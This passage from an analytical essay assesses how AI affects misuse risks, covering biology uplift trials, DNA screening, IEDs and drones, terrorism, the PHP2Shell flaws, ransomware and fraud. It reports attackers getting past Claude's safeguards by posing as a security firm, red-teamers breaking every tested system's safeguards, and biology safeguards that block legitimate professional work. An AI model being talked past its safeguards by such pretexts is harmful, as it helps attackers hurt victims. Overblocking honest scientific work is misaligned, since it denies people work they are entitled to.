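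These judgements are compatible with Hong and colleagues' findings, because they concern later models and people who know some science, and because a company deciding on safeguards has reason to assume the worst when its tests are unclear. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) argues that people with basic university biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can recognise a bad answer. Hong and colleagues found no sign that experience changed the benefit, but they had excluded anyone with much experience.

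In November 2026, the AI developer Reflection reached a more reassuring conclusion about its model Beam. In a trial described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous known virus, using either Beam or Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Plans made with Beam scored lower, and Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift. However, the trial was very small and its results were not statistically significant. It also compared the two models only with each other, so it could not show how novices would have done without AI.

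Most published AI trials test biology, although Aum Shinrikyo, the only group to have tried both kinds of weapon on a large scale, succeeded only with chemical ones. If Danzig is right that a trained person can follow a chemical recipe, clear written advice may help a chemist more than a biologist. Gas cannot cause as much harm as a contagious disease, which may be why researchers have studied gas less.

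### From an average novice to a real plot

A trial like Hong's measures a group's average performance, but an attack needs only one skilled person. Five of the 76 people without AI finished the core tasks in eight weeks. If a group recruited 20 similar volunteers and gave them the same conditions, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 74%. An organisation with Aum's numbers could do that, and its members might work harder than students paid by the hour.

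Those conditions were easier than a real plot's. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, simplified some tasks and kept them separate. Participants didn't have to hide from the police, recruit accomplices or decide what to do with the result. Aum failed even though it had a laboratory. A plot succeeds only if every stage does, so making the laboratory stage 1.4 times as likely to work would make the whole plot 1.4 times as likely to succeed, which may still be very unlikely. If AI helped at several stages, the gains would multiply, and the studies of planning suggest that it helps more with planning than with laboratory work.

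METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, writes in its account of the trial that researchers don't yet know whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect in the real world. It also notes that the trial covered only one threat, a novice doing established laboratory work. Testing whether AI helps a team of experts design something new would be much harder, and the experts may be the more dangerous group.

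Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to estimate the risk implied by laboratory success. Before they knew the trial's results, the median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The median fell to 0.2% after they saw the results. They would raise their estimate to 0.7% if a later trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. A fivefold increase in the success rate would therefore roughly double their initial estimate. The risk may rise less than the success rate partly because their definition includes laboratory accidents, which don't depend on novices. These are guesses about an event with almost no precedent, and the middle half of the first forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

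The scarcity of past chemical and biological attacks is weaker evidence about rare, very deadly outbreaks than about small attacks, though some people infer from it that AI will change little with these weapons either.

### Screening DNA orders and guarding the models

Someone who wants to build a virus from its sequence needs the DNA, and most laboratories buy theirs from specialised companies. DNA synthesis is therefore a possible chokepoint, because these companies can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Nobel had no equivalent way to screen dynamite orders. The check works however the customer learned biology, including from a chatbot.

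Many of the largest DNA suppliers have screened orders voluntarily since 2009, through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. But a customer refused by one company can try another that doesn't screen. In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered that policy to be revised within 90 days. Sixteen months later the physician Céline Gounder still counted DNA screening among the gaps in American rules (Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*).

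In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI-designed versions of dangerous proteins could get past some of the software used to screen DNA orders. Before publishing, the team worked with suppliers to update the software, which then caught most of the versions, but not all. The adaptation lag was only months in this case because the defenders found the problem first. Screening would not have stopped Aum or the anthrax letters, since neither depended on ordering DNA.

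The other main defence is inside the AI models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company offers the public a version of its strongest model with biology safeguards and gives vetted organisations a less restricted one. The safeguards also hinder honest users. Claude Fable 5 passes questions about virology or toxicology to a weaker model, and the company concedes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology. Gounder describes five cases from Anthropic's records in which scientists, rather than novices, used Claude for worrying research. Anthropic blocked them, though no law required it to.

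Safeguards have become harder to break. UK AISI's experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as they had needed for another model six months older, but they still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. In Zhang's study, nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from models that had safeguards.

None of this holds for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Users can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. UK AISI estimated in late 2025 that such models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so safeguards on a closed model may delay misuse by only about that long. METR's account proposes laboratory trials about twice a year, with developers tightening their safeguards if a trial finds a danger. Hong's trial ended in August 2025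 and its results came out the following February, a delay that would make the warning too late for a model people had already downloaded.

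## Improvised bombs and cheap drones, 2003 to 2026

Researchers have only a handful of germ attacks to study, but the American military recorded 94,679 incidents involving homemade bombs, or improvised explosive devices (IEDs), in Afghanistan between 2006 and 2014. Insurgents hid these bombs along the roads that patrols had to use, both in Afghanistan and in Iraq after the American invasion of 2003. *Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2017) puts the cost of a bomb at between five and several hundred dollars.

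IEDs caused 60% of American deaths in Iraq and half of those in Afghanistan, more than 3,500 in total, according to *How the IED Won* (Shell, 2017). Shell, a US Navy bomb-disposal officer, points out that the weapon also lowered the risk to the attacker, who no longer had to show himself to shoot at a patrol and could be somewhere else when it arrived.

### Billions of dollars against a $265 bomb

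In 2006 the Pentagon turned a 12-person army task force into JIEDDO, an organisation for defeating IEDs that grew to $21 billion, according to the Center for Public Integrity. By the end of the 2009 fiscal year the Pentagon had also devoted $22.7 billion to MRAPs, heavy trucks built to survive a blast, according to GAO, Congress's auditor.

Shell gives the example of a $265 bomb that could disable a $525,000 armoured vehicle. In 2011 insurgents used 16,500 IEDs against American troops in Afghanistan, including those the troops found in time. At $265 each, those bombs would have cost about $4.4 million. The United States was spending roughly $4 billion a year on anti-IED research, about 900 times as much. The comparison leaves out the insurgents' wages and the bombers who died, but those could hardly close the gap.

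If spending to counter improvised bombs worked, insurgents should have needed more bombs to cause each casualty. They did in Iraq, but the evidence from Afghanistan is much less encouraging.

| Source | Place and period | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | Iraq, over the war | Attacks per casualty | Rose from 5 to 20 |
| Shell | Afghanistan, to 2010 | Attacks per casualty | Fell from 14 to 11 |
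| Shell | Both wars, to 2011 | Bombs found and cleared | Rose from 40% to 60% |
| Trebbi and colleagues | Afghanistan, 2006–2014 | Bombs that exploded | About 39%, with no fall |
| Trebbi and colleagues | Afghanistan, 2006–2014 | Explosions that hurt coalition troops | About 30%, with no fall |

The two sources seem to disagree about whether troops got better at finding bombs. Shell's figures begin in the earliest months of the wars, when troops had little equipment for finding them, so much of the improvement may have come before 2006. The 39% also counts bombs that troops found in storage. Without those, about 46% exploded.

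The number of attacks per casualty depends heavily on what the analyst includes. *Pentagon Report Shows Huge Jump in IED Attacks in Afghanistan* (2010) gives 1,453 explosions and 805 coalition troops killed or wounded for March to May 2010, or one casualty for every 1.8 explosions. Shell's figure for that year is one casualty for every 11 attacks. He may count bombs that never exploded, but that would probably explain only part of the difference. The think tank CSIS, in *Afghan and Iraqi Metrics and the IED Threat* (2010), warned that analysts could present the same raw data in many ways.

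The targets also changed. From 2010 onward, Afghan soldiers took over from coalition troops, who travelled in armoured vehicles. The Afghan soldiers usually travelled in ordinary pickup trucks, so a larger share of explosions hurt someone, though that share changed little for any one type of unit.

Economists Rohlfs and Sullivan object to measuring casualties per attack, because a new vehicle affects when, where and how insurgents attack. If bombers save their largest bombs for the best-armoured trucks, for example, those trucks will seem less protective than they are. Rohlfs and Sullivan counted each unit's total casualties instead. Inside Defense's *MRAP Money* reports their finding that in infantry units, every seven medium-armoured vehicles saved one life, at a cost of $1 million to $2 million per life. The MRAP cost $600,000 and saved no more lives than the medium vehicles.

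The Pentagon said troops in an MRAP were 14 times more likely to survive an explosion than troops in a Humvee, according to Breaking Defense's *The Great MRAP Debate* (2012). Both claims could be true, because an MRAP can protect its passengers very well in a given blast and still save few lives overall if insurgents respond by attacking soldiers on foot.

Insurgents adapted to most of the new equipment. JIEDDO spent $2.3 billion on jammers to block radio-controlled bombs, and insurgents switched to other triggers. In 2006 and 2007 troops pushed rollers ahead of their vehicles to set bombs off early, but by the end of 2007 insurgents had redesigned their bombs so that the rollers no longer protected the vehicles. When troops brought metal detectors, insurgents built bombs with little metal, and in 2010 the coalition sent radar to find those.

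Trebbi and colleagues argue that the spending was not necessarily wasted, because the bombs would probably have become more effective without it. A flat casualty rate can't prove this, since the rate would also have stayed flat if neither the defences nor the bombs had improved. But the record of each side adapting to the other makes their explanation more likely.

Bombings in Iraq fell sharply only after June 2007, when more American troops had arrived and Sunni tribesmen had begun working with them against the insurgents. IEDs wounded about 336 American soldiers a month between 2004 and 2008 and about 25 a month in 2010. As with the anarchists, politics seems to have done more than equipment to reduce the attacks in Iraq. In Afghanistan, coalition casualties fell largely because Afghan forces took over the fighting, and IED attacks on those forces rose by 124% in 2012.

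### Islamic State's drones over Mosul

In October 2016 two Kurdish soldiers examined a drone that Islamic State had sent, and a bomb hidden inside it killed them. Within months the group was dropping small bombs from ordinary camera drones. Rassler (2018), in *The Islamic State and Drones*, reports 60 to more than 100 such attacks a month in Iraq and Syria at the peak in spring 2017, during the battle for Mosul. An American general recalled a day when 70 drones were in the air and his side could respond only with small arms.

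The drones killed few people, but they frightened soldiers and civilians, guided suicide drivers through the streets and helped aim mortars. Rassler writes that Islamic State's simple changes to the drones were easy to copy. Getting enough drones was harder, and the group bought drones and parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries, partly through firms that two Bangladeshi brothers had set up. It also had a central bureaucracy to manage production.

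The coalition tried to block commercial drones through their own software by marking all of Mosul as a no-fly zone. Islamic State reportedly found workarounds during the same battle, though Rassler isn't sure they worked. By September 2017, observers reported only seven of the group's drones in a month. The group was losing its cities and workshops at the time, so the decline is weak evidence of how well the defences worked.

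In February 2017, Stratfor, a company that sells geopolitical forecasts, predicted in *Beyond the Buzz* that the technique would be hard to replicate outside Islamic State's core territory. The prediction looked sound at the end of that year. But Rassler expected other groups to use similar drones in other wars, and he was right.

### Who the drones kill in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine made small armed drones an ordinary weapon. From 2023, both armies used large numbers of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into the target while watching video from the drone's camera. These drones can cost a few hundred dollars.

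Most estimates attribute 70% to 80% of battlefield casualties in the Ukraine war to drones. Latvia's intelligence service gives that range for deaths and injuries on both sides, according to AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026). Russian military doctors interviewed about 6,000 wounded soldiers and found that drones had injured more than 75%, artillery 20% and small arms 4%, according to *Over 75% of Russian occupiers’ injuries are caused by Ukrainian UAV strikes*. A radio expert attributed 70% of injuries near the Ukrainian city of Pokrovsk to drones, but his figure comes from one unnamed medical facility, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction*.

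These estimates agree more closely than their quality justifies. Gigafact (2026), a fact-checking service, notes that nobody can verify the military figures. The Russian survey could include only soldiers who lived long enough to reach a doctor. IStories (2025), the Russian news outlet that reported the survey, says the doctors' earlier research grouped drone wounds with other blast and shrapnel wounds. The physician Mike Shertz complains in *FPV Drone Casualties in Ukraine* that published data rarely come with an explanation of how they were collected. Drones are very probably the leading cause of casualties, but their exact share is uncertain.

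We also can't infer from a large share how many extra people drones have killed, because an army short of shells may use drones for work that artillery would otherwise have done.

Cheap drones seem to have made it harder to take territory. The Latvian report concludes that they make the war more dynamic at close range but reduce either side's chance of a breakthrough. Russian advances largely stalled in 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent (2026). Soldiers who move in the open are easier to find and hit than soldiers who stay under cover. Glaser and Kaufmann define the balance between offence and defence by the cost of taking territory, so by their definition drones have probably shifted it toward defence, even though they make killing cheaper.

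### Insurgents and cartels

ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) counts 469 non-state armed groups that used drones in at least one attack in the five years to late 2025, including 58 that did so for the first time in 2025. ACLED, which monitors conflicts, includes militias, gangs and drug cartels in this count. It recorded such groups operating drones in at least 17 countries in 2025, among them Mexico, Colombia, Syria and Myanmar.

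The number of groups using drones shows how widely drones have spread but not how much harm they do. Attack counts vary with the source, but two counts for Colombia both rose steeply from 2023 to 2025. The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) reports that ACLED recorded one drone attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry counted none, 61 and 333. The counts may differ partly because ACLED counts events rather than strikes, and can classify a drone strike during a gun battle as part of the battle.

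Death tolls are harder to interpret. Drones killed at least 2,670 people in Sudan's civil war in 2025, according to The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026). The UN counted more than 1,630 civilians killed by drones there between January and October 2026 (Bernacchi, *Drone Strikes Killed More Than 1,630 Civilians in Sudan*, 2026). Both figures combine attacks by the army and by its paramilitary enemy, the Rapid Support Forces. The army's suppliers include foreign states that make large military drones, so neither figure measures what cheap drones can do. Drone deaths in 2025 were seven times those of 2024, but drone attacks rose by only 81%, so the average attack killed almost four times as many people.

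The clearest case of insurgents gaining from cheap drones is in Mali. The separatists now called the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA) say that Ukrainians gave them a 30-day course in 2023 because Russian forces were fighting for Mali's government. The FLA first used exploding drones in battle in July 2024. Drone attacks by JNIM, the local al-Qaeda affiliate, had begun in September 2023, when it dropped two bombs that didn't explode. By mid-November 2026, JNIM, the FLA and the FLA's predecessors had carried out 235 drone attacks in four countries, 187 of them by JNIM, according to ACLED data in *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026).

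ADF Magazine reports that insurgents carried out nearly 60 drone attacks across Africa in 2025, almost triple the number in 2024. If this count and the count of 235 attacks use the same definition, most of the 235 must have happened in 2026. The definitions may differ, since analysts disagree so much about Colombia.

Drones reduced the advantage that jets and helicopters had given Mali's government over opponents with almost no aircraft. In April 2026 the FLA and JNIM attacked together, using drones against Malian and Russian forces, and the FLA said it had retaken Kidal. This fits Orwell's argument that cheap weapons help the weak, although the two groups also had thousands of square kilometres of desert to hide in and, in the FLA's case, some foreign training.

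### What it costs to stop a drone

The cost-exchange ratio compares what a defender spends to stop one weapon with what the attacker spends on it:

*cost-exchange ratio = defender's cost per drone stopped ÷ attacker's cost per drone*

Suppose a drone costs $500 and a defender fires $400,000 missiles that hit 80% of the time. The defender spends $500,000 on average for each drone stopped, or 1,000 times the drone's cost. These figures and the others in the following table are invented.

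| Defence | Price | Drones stopped | Cost per drone stopped | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | $400,000 | 0.8 | $500,000 | 1,000 |
| Interceptor drone | $1,500 | 0.5 | $3,000 | 6 |
| Net over a road | $20,000 | 100 | $200 | 0.4 |
| Jammer, before attackers adapt slowly | $30,000 | 300 | $100 | 0.2 |
| Jammer, before attackers adapt quickly | $30,000 | 30 | $1,000 | 2 |

Despite the bad cost ratio, firing the missile is sensible if the drone would otherwise destroy a $5 million aircraft. The difficulty comes when the attacker sends more drones. A defender with 100 missiles would run out after stopping about 80 drones, which cost the attacker only $40,000.

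Nets and jammers cost far less per drone stopped, but a net protects only what is under it, and a jammer's value depends on how long it keeps working. In the example, if the attacker adapts faster, the same jammer costs ten times as much per drone stopped, which turns a good cost ratio into a bad one.

Attackers in Ukraine did adapt. A jammer breaks the radio link between pilot and drone, so from 2024 both armies increasingly used drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable and need no radio. To protect against drones, armies hung nets over supply roads, and some units stopped driving near the front. On one road near Pokrovsk, where Russian drones hit two or three vehicles a day in 2025, Ukrainian soldiers carried supplies in on foot. Avoiding vehicles slowed both supply and evacuation. The Russian doctors found that the time to get a wounded soldier to surgery had tripled to 14.5 hours.

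The adaptation lag is hard to measure in these wars because no defence has stayed effective for long. The rollers in Afghanistan worked for about a year, and the no-fly zone over Mosul may have worked for only weeks. Poorer governments may take much longer to find even a temporary defence. More than three years after JNIM's first drone attack, Mali's foreign minister still called his army's ability to adapt "a critical issue".

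### What AI adds so far

AI offers attackers another way around jamming. Software on the drone can recognise a target in the camera's picture and keep steering toward it after the radio link fails. This also helps an inexperienced pilot, because the last few seconds of a flight are the hardest. Russia and Ukraine both use such systems, but in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (March 2026) judged from the fighting there and in the Middle East that autonomous weapons were "still a work in progress".

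Drone attacks by insurgents and cartels have spread mostly without AI. Islamic State's drones in 2017 needed none, and the attacks in Mali developed from methods that relied on human pilots. Brookings' *Cascading chaos* makes the same point about earlier attacks but predicts that AI will make later ones deadlier through swarms and automatic target recognition. The recent growth in drone attacks therefore can't be used to measure AI's effect.

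### Fishman's argument

Brian Fishman directed research at West Point's Combating Terrorism Center and later led Facebook's work against terrorist groups. He thinks discussions of AI and terrorism concentrate too much on mass killing. He takes the danger of new germ weapons seriously, but expects AI to help small groups in a less dramatic way, by letting them hit chosen targets from a distance.

Armies have long had accurate long-range weapons. Terrorists without them have relied on ambushes and suicide bombers, so they needed recruits who were willing to die. A drone that finds its own target would remove that need. Of the four costs of an attack, AI would reduce the skill required and, above all, the risk to the attacker.

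Fishman expects terrorists to accept autonomous weapons before armies do. Armies worry that these weapons will miss, waste money or kill the wrong people. Software that can only tell a large vehicle from a small one, or sort people by their clothing, is too crude for most military uses. But it may be good enough for someone who wants to murder members of a particular group and doesn't care which ones. Free open-weight models can already do this sorting on small computers, according to Fishman, and no company can monitor a model that runs on the attacker's own machine.

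Fishman also argues that small attacks can have large political effects, and predicts that terrorists will use AI in such attacks within the next few years. His proposals include physical barriers and jamming at likely targets, clearer criminal laws, and better monitoring by companies that host open-weight models. He discloses that he co-founded a company that sells safety services to AI developers, and so has a commercial interest in the subject. His comparison with the Kalashnikov is less convincing than he suggests, because the weaker side was winning more wars long before that rifle spread.

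### Supply chains and sponsors

The history of drones so far gives more support to the view that organisation matters most. Islamic State needed its network of companies, the FLA had Ukrainian trainers, and the Houthi rebels in Yemen are helping Somali groups develop drones. The Rapid Support Forces in Sudan get their drones through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates. On this view, better software would help a group that already had suppliers, explosives and trained people, but would not replace them.

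CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects AI's effect to be more limited than pessimists fear, based on how terrorists have used earlier technologies. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, which covers Islamic State, Broekaret and Clarke think AI makes the worst cases worse but only moderately increases the harm from likelier ones, such as propaganda and planning. They also say that many small gains could add up to a large one.

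Islamic State's West African branch is evidence that a group can produce drones without a state sponsor. ABC News' *A militant group in Nigeria ramps up homemade drones for attacks* (2026) describes a report by the Institute for Security Studies, based on interviews with insurgents and intelligence sources. According to the report, the branch has moved from looting drones to making them in its own workshops. But the branch is a large organisation with its own specialists, and UN experts say Islamic State sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to its groups in the region. Even so, ACLED attributes only 15 drone attacks to the branch since 2024, compared with JNIM's 187.

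These examples all concern groups that carry out long campaigns, but Fishman also worries about individuals and very small groups. A person planning one attack doesn't need 16 suppliers. Breaking Defense (2026) argues that many terrorist attacks fail because of technical incompetence and poor logistics, and that easier access to information could help with both. If so, AI would make the most difference to the attackers who now fail most often, and counts of drone attacks by established armed groups would be a poor way to detect that effect.

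## Hacking, fraud and fake images

For more than a decade, people who lack the skill to attack a computer have been able to pay a service to do it. For a monthly fee, websites called booters flood any site the customer chooses with traffic until it stops responding. The largest, Webstresser, charged as little as €15 a month. According to Europol, the EU's police agency, it had 136,000 registered users when police closed it in April 2018, and its customers had launched about four million attacks.

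### Attacks for rent before AI

Closing booters reduced attacks only temporarily. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues compared police actions with five years of attack records. Court cases had no consistent effect, and taking down a single booter reduced attacks only briefly. An FBI operation in December 2018 that combined takedowns with arrests cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks.

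Developers of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, also leased their software to affiliates, who broke into networks and shared the ransom. The developer of LockBit, one of the most widely used programs, typically took 20%. American prosecutors say the LockBit group attacked more than 2,500 victims in at least 120 countries and collected at least $500 million. An affiliate didn't have to write the software or build a site for negotiating with victims, and could buy stolen passwords from other criminals, so it needed much less organisation than a gang once would have.

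Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransomware victims paid $1.25 billion in 2023 and about $814 million in 2024. Payments fell partly because more victims refused to pay. Coveware, which negotiates for victims, reported that 85% of its clients paid in early 2019 and 25% in late 2024, though its clients may not be typical.

Insurers covered many of the ransoms, so they had a strong reason to act. In late 2021 the broker Marsh found that American cyber insurance cost 130% more than a year earlier. Insurers also began to require backups and a second login step before covering a firm. Microsoft changed Office to block macros (small programs inside documents) in files from the internet. The security company Proofpoint then saw attackers' use of macros fall by about 66% in eight months, but the attackers switched to other kinds of file. In February 2024 British and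 American police seized the servers of the ransomware group LockBit. The group was back online within a week, but its income fell by about 79% in the second half of that year, according to Chainalysis.

These responses overlapped, so it is hard to say which had the most effect. Ransom payments also exclude most of the harm. In 2024 criminals attacked Change Healthcare, which processes American medical bills. Its owner paid a $22 million ransom but put the total cost of the attack at about $3.1 billion.

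### What AI did in real break-ins

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed accounts of AI-assisted hacking, because the attackers used its models. In September 2025 a group that the company believes worked for the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets, built the system that directed Claude, and made four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as when to move from scouting a network to breaking in. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences.

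Only a few of the attacks succeeded. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. The 80–90% figure is a share of the labour. It doesn't measure how many break-ins would have failed without AI, since a government could have hired more hackers instead.

AI may matter more to a lone criminal, who can do less without it. In August 2025 Anthropic described someone who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. In the risk model of Murray and colleagues, this is a rise in attempts per attacker. Both accounts come from Anthropic, which makes Claude and released too little technical detail for outsiders to check them.

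AI models' scores on hacking tests have risen quickly. UK AISI found that models completed about 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and about half by late 2025. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. Completing the whole sequence is more significant than a high average score because an attack fails if any step fails, but the simulated network had no defenders watching it.

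According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the flaws in real software, which put it in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams. The report cautions that tests in controlled settings often overestimate how useful AI is in practice.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a free programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws known as PHP2Shell. Under the right conditions, the flaws let a stranger run commands on a server without logging in.

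A developer had seen the first signs of the main flaw in 2024, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The flaw was in how PHP manages memory, which nearly every request to a PHP website depends on. Nobody could show at the time that it was exploitable, and each proposed fix risked breaking other software or creating a new weakness. The security team needed consensus to act and couldn't reach it, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers, calls this "a structural failure".

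Researchers using AI removed the doubt about how dangerous the flaw was. The foundation had PHP's code scanned with Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, and on 30 July the security firm Calif began an audit through an OpenAI programme. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported a way to take over servers. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security company Wiz found another route later in the month. Fixing the flaw then became the foundation's top priority.

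OpenAI's claim that advanced AI found the flaws before attackers did, reported by Constantin (2026) in *PHP2Shell*, is only partly right. A person had noticed the problem two years earlier, and at least one attacker seems to have known about it before the fix. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, a running digest of the coverage, quotes Amazon's finding that someone tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the public release. Amazon could not tell whether the attacker had discovered them or obtained leaked details.

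The maintainers spent ten weeks on the fix and gave it in advance to companies that run large numbers of servers. On 20 October the flaws' reference numbers began to circulate online. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif had mistakenly published a video of its attack working. Calif deleted it, but copies spread. According to the foundation, the security firm Chainguard released software containing the fix early the next day, before the agreed time. Attackers could study that software to work out the flaws while most PHP users were still waiting for the fix. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's requests for comment.

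The foundation made its announcement a day early. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline while they installed the fix, and many security experts expected a wave of break-ins.

The wave of attacks had not come by the end of October. Whittaker (2026) admits in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that he had expected one. Security companies measured the attacks with software that blocks suspicious requests and with deliberately exposed decoy servers. The main counts come from CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) and Dream's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers* (2026).

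| Source | Dates in October | Attempts or targets | Confirmed successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdSec | 21–25 | 10,073 blocked attempts | None known |
| GreyNoise | 21–28 | 209,276 attempts | 2, both on decoys |
| Dream | Mostly 23–24 | 240 firewalls on a target list | 24 or 25 |

We can't get a useful success rate by dividing successes by attempts. Half of the 1,187 sources CrowdSec recorded sent only one request in five days. The known methods need several requests to the same server, so most of these sources were probably running tools that could not have worked. Both of the successes GreyNoise recorded came from one attacker.

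The flaws were hard to exploit on an ordinary website. An attacker's requests had to reach the same part of the server's memory in the right order, and on a busy site other visitors' requests kept interfering. The public attack programs did not work on a standard PHP installation. CrowdSec saw the number of addresses targeting an earlier flaw, React2Shell, grow 27-fold between the second and sixth days. For PHP2Shell, the number of new addresses settled at about 130 a day.

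Some early reports of success were wrong. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, the security firm Palo Alto Networks linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws, then withdrew the claim two days later. A researcher recorded 35 successful attacks on his decoys, but he had set them up to be easy to exploit.

Skilled attackers did much better. Dream, a security company, found the files of what appeared to be a Chinese campaign against one brand of firewall. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reports that the attackers started with about 19,000 firewalls exposed to the internet and narrowed them to 240 in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. They wrote their own version of the attack and combined it with a second flaw to take full control. Dream told Greig that the attackers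 broke into 24 firewalls, though its own account gives 25 servers. On 22 of the firewalls, the attackers left only a way to get back in later. On the other two, which belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government, they went on to steal passwords.

Dream also found that the attackers had installed Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. This doesn't show how much AI helped them, since people able to adapt an unpublished attack to a particular firewall might have succeeded without it.

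In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the industry had overreacted. The small number of known break-ins suggests that it had, but the secret head start for large hosting companies and the rush to patch probably kept the number down. The attack is also hard to carry out, but that may change. The security firm Trail of Bits says it has an unpublished version that works reliably on standard servers. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that on 19 November the maintainers fixed seven more critical flaws, including one that their October fix had not completely closed.

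### Who can patch in time

Once the fix for a software flaw is public, attackers can study it to find the flaw and target anyone who hasn't installed the fix. If AI shortens the time they need to turn a fix into a working attack, an organisation that patches within hours loses little, but one that patches every few months is exposed for almost all the time between patches.

Many servers will stay exposed for years. One analysis that Greig cites counted 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of which reported versions that the maintainers no longer fix. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of all vulnerable PHP systems may never get a patch.

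*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* explains why so many organisations have weak defences. Only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used a second login step, and 19% had trained any staff in security in the previous year. This may have been a sensible gamble, because weak targets far outnumbered the people able to attack them. Many skilled attackers could earn a good living legally, and the rest risked arrest.

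Suppose that breaking into a small firm costs a skilled criminal $5,000 in time and offers a one in ten chance of a $20,000 ransom. The expected return is $2,000, so the attack isn't worth the cost. If AI cuts that cost to $500, the firm becomes worth attacking even though its defences are no worse. The paper predicts that firms like this will invest in security mostly after an attack has hurt them. Arrests may also become rarer, because investigators often identify hackers by habits such as reusing code, and AI could leave fewer such traces.

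The paper may overstate the danger to small firms that let someone else run their servers. DreamHost, a large hosting company, installed the PHP fixes across its entire network, so its customers didn't need a security team. Almost four hours before PHP released its fix, CrowdSec sent its users a rule that blocked the attack. The firms in most danger run old software themselves or have devices, such as firewalls, that nobody updates.

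AI also gives defenders more work. Between 1 July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and dealt with more than 100 reports that were duplicates, invalid or impossible to reproduce. AI helps the team sort reports, but a person makes each decision and works on each fix. Whittaker notes that bug reports are increasing while the number of contributors stays about the same.

Lohn collected nine arguments that hacking favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and concluded that AI will strengthen some and weaken others. The PHP case supports this conclusion. AI gave the maintainers ten weeks they might not otherwise have had, but it didn't help protect servers whose owners will never install the fix.

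### How much fraud is AI fraud?

Losses from internet crime reported to the FBI rose from $16.6 billion in 2024 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. People mentioned AI in about 22,000 of the 2025 complaints and reported losing about $893 million, roughly 4% of that year's total. Even if none of those losses would have happened without AI, they would account for only about a fifth of the increase.

The true share could be higher or lower. Victims can't tell whether a well-written message came from a person or a program, so many won't mention AI. But some of those who did mention it would have lost money to an ordinary fraud anyway, and some may have been wrong about what fooled them.

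Experiments show more clearly what AI makes cheaper. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent deceptive emails to 101 volunteers. About 12% of those who got a generic spam message clicked on the link, compared with 54% of those who got a personal message from a human expert and 54% of those who got one that an AI system had researched and written by itself. A criminal could now use AI to send messages as effective as the expert's to thousands of people at very little cost. But a click doesn't always lead to a loss, because the criminal still has to get the money out and banks may stop the payment.

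AI can also imitate particular people. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the firm's finance chief and other colleagues. Such cases are a small part of fraud.

Fraud was already a huge business when it depended on human labour. In 2023 the UN's human rights office reported estimates that criminal groups were forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to run online scams. Some of these groups paid little for labour, so AI may save them less money than it appears to. It probably helps them more by translating fluently into any language and letting each worker handle more victims.

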